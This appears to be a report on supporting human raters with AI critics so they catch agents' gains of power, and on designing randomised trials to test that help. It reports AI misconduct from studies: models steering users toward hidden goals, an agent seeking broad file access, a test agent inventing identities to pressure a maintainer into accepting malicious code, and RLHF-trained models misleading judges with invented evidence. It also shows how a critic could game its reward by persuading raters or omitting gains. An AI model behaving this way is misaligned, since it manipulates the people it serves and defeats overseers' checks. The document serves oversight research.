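Current models are very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. The partner was either a model instructed to persuade with information or a human, and participants were not told which. A control group talked to a model about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and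 professional canvassers. The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

In the first two experiments, the models shifted opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and, in the third experiment, the canvassers by 5.9. Some debaters then used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

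The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

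A rater is probably harder to persuade than these participants, who were giving opinions on policy and had no record to consult. A rater knows that a model wrote the critique, can open the approval log, and often has a question with a right answer. But a rater also records the label within minutes, when persuasion is strongest. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a label stays on record after the persuasion wears off. The findings on volume suggest capping the number of claims in a critique as a simple precaution.

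Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, studied advice about particular decisions, which is closer to a rater's work. They had 120 people make four decisions each while talking to a model. In two of the four, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker of two candidates hired. In one scenario, a coding agent helping to set up a website tried to get access to the user's entire home directory, a direct gain of power.

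People decided as the model wanted in 65.4 percent of these cases, though some would probably have done so anyway. For half of the participants, a second model, the warden, read the conversation and could send the user private warnings. With the warden, the figure fell to 30.4 percent. When the adviser was honest, however, the warnings lowered the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. In the file scenario, users whom the warden had made wary of an honest agent typically offered it narrower access, such as a few specific files, which raters who care about least privilege would call an improvement.

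Researchers told these advisers to pursue a hidden goal, but agents have also pressed people for approval on their own initiative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that an agent in one of its tests invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Training that rewards being believed

A model can also learn to mislead people without a hidden goal, if its training rewards their approval. The best-known experiment on this, which Ngo and colleagues cite, is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers trained small models with rewards meant to imitate human approval, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program.

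Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely changed how often the models were right. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 30 to 48 percent. For wrong answers about the texts, it rose from 41 to 65 percent in one case and from 47 to 70 percent in another. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and contradicted themselves less.

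Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the texts so short that roughly 87 percent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. They also found that the reward model never received the texts. When they fixed both problems in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they put both problems back, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

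The correction is encouraging for critiques that can be checked against a log. When a critique predicts what will happen next year, the conditions that Chandna and colleagues objected to are hard to avoid, because nobody can check the forecast yet.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. On one of the paper's benchmarks, it also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering is the closest of these to a critique that leaves out the main gain of power. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which people's preference data skews the reward, and the skewed reward makes the trained model's behavior drift.

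### What the critic's reward encourages

If a developer rewards a critic whenever the rater who read its critique agrees with it, a weak critique that convinces the rater gets the same reward as a sound one. Having someone other than that rater check each flag is safer. But the scoring rule also affects which gains the critic will report, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a flag earns +1 if a checker confirms it and −1 otherwise. Checkers confirm 90 percent of flags on direct gains, so a direct flag earns $0.9-0.1=0.8$ on average. They confirm only 30 percent of flags on indirect gains, so an indirect flag earns $0.3-0.7=-0.4$ on average, which is less than the zero earned by writing nothing. The critic will learn to report copied passwords and ignore approval summaries, even if most of its indirect flags are right but checkers can't confirm them yet.

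Suppose instead that an unresolved flag scores zero, and a flag loses a point only if a checker refutes it. If checkers refute 10 percent of indirect flags and can't settle the other 60 percent, an indirect flag earns $0.3-0.1=0.2$, so it is worth raising. But this rule invites claims that nobody can settle. A critic might write that an agent "may be gaining informal authority". If checkers confirm 2 percent of such flags and refute 1 percent, each earns 0.01, and the critic gains by adding as many as it can. A small charge for every flag would discourage this:

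| Flag | Confirmed | Refuted | Unresolved | −1 unless confirmed | Unresolved scores 0 | Unresolved scores 0, with a charge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gain | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Indirect gain | 30% | 10% | 60% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Vague worry | 2% | 1% | 97% | −0.96 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The charge has to stay small, since at 0.2 the indirect flag would earn nothing either.

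None of these rules penalises omissions. A critic that leaves out the approval summaries scores zero, just as it would on a harmless record. The developer can penalise an omission only if it already knows about the gain of power, for instance by subtracting a point when the critic doesn't mention it.

The rules also depend on the checkers, because the critic learns to stop raising any kind of gain that the checkers wrongly refute. If the checkers read the critique before they look at the evidence, the critic again earns reward by persuading them. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong, which offers some support for careful checking.

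### Safeguards and their limits

The critic should have no stake in the system it judges. It shouldn't run on the same model as the agent, and its reward shouldn't depend on whether raters accept its advice. A company that sells both agents and critics has a stake that is harder to remove, because it would prefer its agents to look safe. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive models, the companies that build them could still decide which positions the models will argue for.

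A second adviser with no stake in the outcome, or warden, doesn't have to be very capable to limit steering. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, where models also played the users, advisers reached their hidden goals 34.7 percent of the time. A weak warden reduced this to 13.5 percent and a strong one to 10.8 percent. But a warden could also steer the user by exploiting their trust, which participants in the human study rated at 3.9 out of 5. Critics that argue opposite sides can check each other, though the limits of debate apply.

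Quotations let raters check a critique's claims, as long as the quotations are genuine. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists' comments on AI-written reviews included five complaints about misquotation or invented content. Software can compare each quotation with the agent's record and reject any that don't match, but this doesn't show whether a genuine quotation is misleading or whether the critic should have quoted a different step.

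Logging the critic's advice helps the developer tell steering from honest error. The developer keeps each critique, the rater's labels from before and after reading it, and the result of any later check. It can then test whether the critic's mistakes favour particular agents or companies. The log is much less useful for catching omissions. If the critic didn't mention the finance account, only someone who already knew about the account could tell from the log that it was missing.

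People read random samples of cleared records to estimate recall, and these samples can also reveal omissions. A model can speed up the reading by suggesting what might be missing. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that does this for AI-written hospital summaries. Two clinicians reviewed the ten omissions it ranked most likely for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician judged 56 percent of the 250 suggestions to be meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 28 percent. For suggestions from a general model judge, the figures were 33 and 7 percent. Raters would probably disagree at least as much about missing gains of power.

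Automatic audits also miss a lot. *One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, tested two methods. The more sensitive one caught 37 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the complete ones. Its threshold from the test set didn't work for notes from products in use, so a developer would have to set a new one for its own records.

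A developer can also make some omissions easier for raters to catch by requiring the critic to write a line about each change on the software's list of permissions. The rater will then see a blank if the critic skips the finance account, and can dispute the critic's claim if it calls the account necessary. The list doesn't cover influence, so the form also needs a standing question about it, such as who now makes decisions based only on the agent's text.

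## Testing whether the help widens what raters notice

None of these safeguards shows whether raters with an assistant catch more power gains than raters without one. A developer could find out with a randomised trial. It would collect a set of agents' plans, assign raters at random to the first four groups below, and run the assistant by itself on the same plans:

1. Unaided raters read the plan and can look up logs and permissions.
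2. Raters with evidence also see the steps, log entries and permissions that the assistant picked out.
3. Raters with a critique see the same evidence with an explanation and a verdict.
4. Raters with a debate see two models argue about whether the plan contains a power gain.
5. The assistant works alone, and its verdict serves as the label.

Researchers call such groups arms. Raters in every arm should have the same amount of time and answer twice. Aided raters see the help between their two answers, while unaided raters take a second look without it, so the developer can separate the effect of the help from the effect of thinking again.

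*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent trial, which tested people on little-known developments in science and technology rather than on power. Each person read only one debate, so nothing they learned could carry over to another. Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, while questioning a single adviser that was wrong half the time did not improve accuracy. Critiques are still worth testing alongside debate, since a single critique gave Elasky and colleagues' model judges most of the benefit.

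Replacing the raters with models would be cheaper but could give the wrong answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, possibly by chance.

### Why the assistant needs its own arm

Suppose raters catch 38 percent of power gains unaided and 52 percent with a critique, while the assistant alone catches 60 percent. Raters could have caught more gains by copying the assistant, so some of their improvement may come from partial copying rather than better judgement. Without the fifth arm, the developer can't tell which it is.

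This is a common result. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI system was better than the people, adding people usually made the results worse.

Even if aided raters beat the assistant, they may have relied on their own knowledge where they had any and copied the assistant's answers elsewhere. The developer should therefore look separately at the cases where the assistant was wrong. Raters who check its claims will get some of those right, while raters who only copy will get them all wrong.

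### Building cases with a known answer

To measure recall, the developer needs to know which plans contain a gain. It can write seeded cases, which are test cases whose authors know the answer, in matched pairs that differ only in the gain:

| Kind of gain | Plan with the gain | Matched clean plan |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The agent gives itself full administrator rights to restart a server | The agent gives itself the right to restart that server |
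| Indirect | The agent sends managers a summary of each expense report | The agent sends the same summary with the report attached |
| Long-horizon | The agent creates a finance account with no expiry date | The agent creates a finance account that expires when the job ends |

Each rater should see only one plan from a pair, because seeing both would reveal the difference. The two plans should match in length and tone, or raters may learn to spot the style of the seeded ones. The set needs other clean plans, including some that look alarming, such as one where the task really requires administrator rights.

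*FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets, is a good model for these pairs. For 191 hard science questions, it gives a correct solution in numbered steps, a flawed solution, and the number of the first wrong step. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, then revised most of the drafts so that the errors could fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The datasets also include programs with bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice. A developer could choose subtle power gains in the same way, but it should choose gains that some other model missed, because choosing ones that the trial's own assistant missed would make that assistant look worse than it is.

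Recording the exact error lets researchers check whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. In one test from *FindTheFlaws*, models read arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40 percent of them, and human experts did so in 26 percent. A rater might similarly flag the plan with the finance account because of a harmless script the agent wrote, so the trial should count a gain as caught only if the rater names it.

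None of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws* is about power. Their errors are in the solution itself and nearly always lead to a wrong final answer, whereas the approval summaries still get the expense reports out on time. A seeded case about power therefore needs background that a science question doesn't, such as the company's rules, staff and logs. Whoever writes the case should also fill in the chain on the raters' form.

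The writer of a plan can include a gain of power without meaning to. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment with misleading summaries, raters found valid flaws that the writers hadn't intended, averaging 0.18 per summary without help and 0.24 with it. If a rater flags a plan that was meant to contain no gain, someone should check whether the gain is real before the developer counts the flag as a false alarm.

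### Sandwiching

Experts should do those checks, and a design called sandwiching specifies when they take part. Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts do the task with the model's help but without any help from the experts, who judge how well they did only at the end.

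In the power trial, the raters would be the non-experts. The experts might be a financial controller and a security auditor who know how the company handles old accounts. These experts should judge the labels without knowing which arm of the trial each one came from.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how close non-experts' supervision comes to that of experts. On Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, people scored 57.2 percent alone and 75.4 percent with a model's help, and an earlier estimate put experts at 90 percent. The help closed 18.2 of the 32.8 points between unaided people and experts, or 55 percent of the gap. The model alone scored 65.6 percent at best, enough to close 26 percent of the gap.

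That experiment was only a partial test. It used existing answer keys instead of experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question, which raters judging real power gains wouldn't. The researchers also dropped the best unaided performer from each of two groups of five, because someone who knows the answers doesn't count as a non-expert. A trial on power gains should screen raters for expertise beforehand, since dropping people after seeing their scores can bias the result.

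### When nobody knows the answer yet

Sandwiching assumes the experts know the answer. They can confirm that a finance account has no expiry date, but not whether anyone will delete it next year. The developer can still look in three places for a standard to score raters against, though each has its own weaknesses.

A simulation of the company could run a year of expense reports many times, with and without the approval summaries, and record which expenses managers question. This gives an answer within hours and compares the same company with and without the gain of power. But whoever writes the simulation chooses how often its managers open reports, and that choice largely determines the result. If a model plays the managers, a critic built on the same model will probably predict their behavior better than it would predict real people's.

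A developer could give raters the early records of a real, completed project from two years ago and score their answers against what happened later. But nobody knows what would have happened without the agent. A harmless outcome also doesn't prove that a flag was wrong, because a new account is a gain of access even if nobody misuses it. Companies may mainly remember the projects that went badly, and the assistant's training data may include reports of a well-known failure.

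A panel of experts can judge a plan today, but its members may disagree. *FindTheFlaws* had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical questions, which the researchers had chosen mostly because GPT-4 got them wrong. On 97 of them, neither clinician gave the official answer. The researchers marked those 97 as unreliable and left them out of the main results. A power trial could treat disputed gains the same way, provided it reports how many there were, because the gains that experts dispute may also be the hardest for raters.

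Experts can also defer to a model. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* could read GPT-4's answer before giving their own. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that the model did badly on this set. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model 58 percent of the time, down from 69, and agreed with the official answer more often. The other clinicians showed no such change. To be safe, the panel shouldn't see the assistant's critiques before it votes. The developer also can't replace the panel with several models, because models can agree with each other and still disagree with experts, as *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out.

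The developer would do best to score the present facts and the forecast separately. Whoever wrote a seeded case knows for certain that the account will keep working unless somebody acts, so raters' answers about that can be marked right or wrong. For the forecast, raters can give a probability, which the developer scores against the simulation or the panel.

### What to measure

The trial should report at least these measures for each arm:

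- recall for direct, indirect and long-horizon gains separately
- the share of clean plans that raters wrongly flag
- recall on gains that the assistant didn't mention
- the share of correct first answers that raters change after reading a wrong critique
- recall on new plans after the help is withdrawn

The third measure shows most directly whether the help widens or narrows what raters notice. The developer first runs the assistant and sorts the seeded gains into those it mentions and those it omits. The developer then compares how many of the omitted gains aided and unaided raters find. If aided raters find fewer, the help has probably drawn their attention away from those gains.

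If the assistant is wrong half the time, the trial quickly collects enough wrong critiques to measure the harm they do. But Recchia and colleagues point out that this doesn't test the more realistic danger that raters defer to an assistant they know is usually right. The trial should therefore use the assistant's own critiques at their natural error rate, even though it will then need more cases.

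*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes a check that passes a false claim from one that a person carries out wrongly, and raters can also fail in either way when they check a critique. A rater who uses an administrator's account to test whether managers can open a folder has carried out the check wrongly. Clearer instructions might prevent that. But if managers can open the folder and never look inside, even a correctly run test won't reveal the problem, so the rater needs a different check.

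Raters' confidence is also worth recording, because a rater who becomes surer of a wrong answer is less likely to ask for a second opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, on claims about COVID-19, judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong gained more confidence from a single adviser than from a debate.

For the last measure, all raters judge a final batch without critiques. If those who had critiques earlier find more gains of power than those who never had any, they have learned what to look for. The nearest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who asked some people about a related topic that the debate hadn't covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the rise was not statistically significant.

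### How many judgements the trial needs

Suppose raters' true recall is $p_1$ without help and $p_2$ with it, and $\bar p$ is the average of the two. The number of judgements of seeded gains that each arm needs is about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance, or power, of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 27 to 45 percent, as with Saunders and colleagues' planted flaws, the formula gives

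$$n=\frac{(1.96\times0.679+0.84\times0.667)^2}{0.18^2}\approx110.$$

Detecting the same rise separately for each of the three kinds of gain requires 330 judgements of seeded gains per arm. If half of the plans are clean, each arm needs 660 judgements in total, and the four arms with raters need 2,640. At ten minutes each, these judgements would take 440 hours.

The 27 and 45 percent each have a standard error of about five points, so the real rise could easily be smaller, and power gains may be harder to explain than flaws in a summary. Detecting a rise from 27 to 37 percent would take about 340 judgements per arm instead of 110. Distinguishing a form of help that gave 45 percent from one that gave 50 would take about 1,560. Comparing all three aided arms with the unaided one also increases the chance of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the 110 to about 150.

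The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but a careful rater will tend to do well on every case. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took an average of 8.8 debates each. If each rater judges $m$ cases and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is $\rho$, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the study needs 209 judgements instead of 110, and 21 raters to make them. With two cases each, it needs only 121 judgements but 61 raters.

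The cases also need to vary. If 110 raters all judged the same finance account, the trial would measure very precisely how people react to that account but provide little evidence about long-horizon gains in general.

### An invented set of results

The figures in this table are invented for a case in which half of the plans contain a gain of power, and the evidence, the critique and the debate all cover the same 60 percent of those gains.

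| Arm | Recall, gains the assistant mentions | Recall, gains it omits | Recall, all gains | Clean plans wrongly flagged | All plans judged correctly | Recall after help is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 50% | 20% | 38% | 10% | 64% | 40% |
| Evidence only | 70% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Critique | 80% | 10% | 52% | 18% | 67% | 33% |
| Debate | 75% | 15% | 51% | 13% | 69% | 37% |
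| Assistant alone | 100% | 0% | 60% | 26% | 67% | Not applicable |

The critique raises raters' overall recall from 38 to 52 percent, but it halves their recall on the gains that the assistant omits, and labels made with it are no more accurate overall than the assistant's own. When raters see only the evidence, overall recall is two points lower than with the critique, but recall on the omitted gains is unchanged and there are no extra false alarms. These results would justify showing raters the evidence and withholding the verdict until they have answered.

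The developer would need a larger trial to be confident of this. To detect a fall from 20 to 10 percent with the same statistical power, each arm needs about 200 judgements of omitted gains. If the assistant omits 40 percent of gains, each arm needs about 500 judgements of seeded gains in total. The developer could reduce that total by including a larger share of omitted gains, then weighting the results to recover the overall figure.

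Other results would justify other decisions:

| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Recall rises on both mentioned and omitted gains, with few extra false alarms | Using the help widely, since raters seem to have learned what to look for |
| Recall rises on mentioned gains and stays the same on omitted ones | Using the help, and looking for the omitted gains by other means |
| Aided raters do no better than the assistant alone on any measure | Using the assistant's labels directly and giving the raters other work |
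| Recall rises only for direct gains | Using the help for direct gains and collecting unaided labels for the rest |
| Recall falls below the unaided arm's after the help is withdrawn | Keeping a separate group of raters who never use the assistant |

If the trial finds no difference, the developer should check how small a difference it could have detected. A trial with 110 judgements per arm would probably miss a ten-point rise in recall, so a null result wouldn't be a good reason to give up on critiques.
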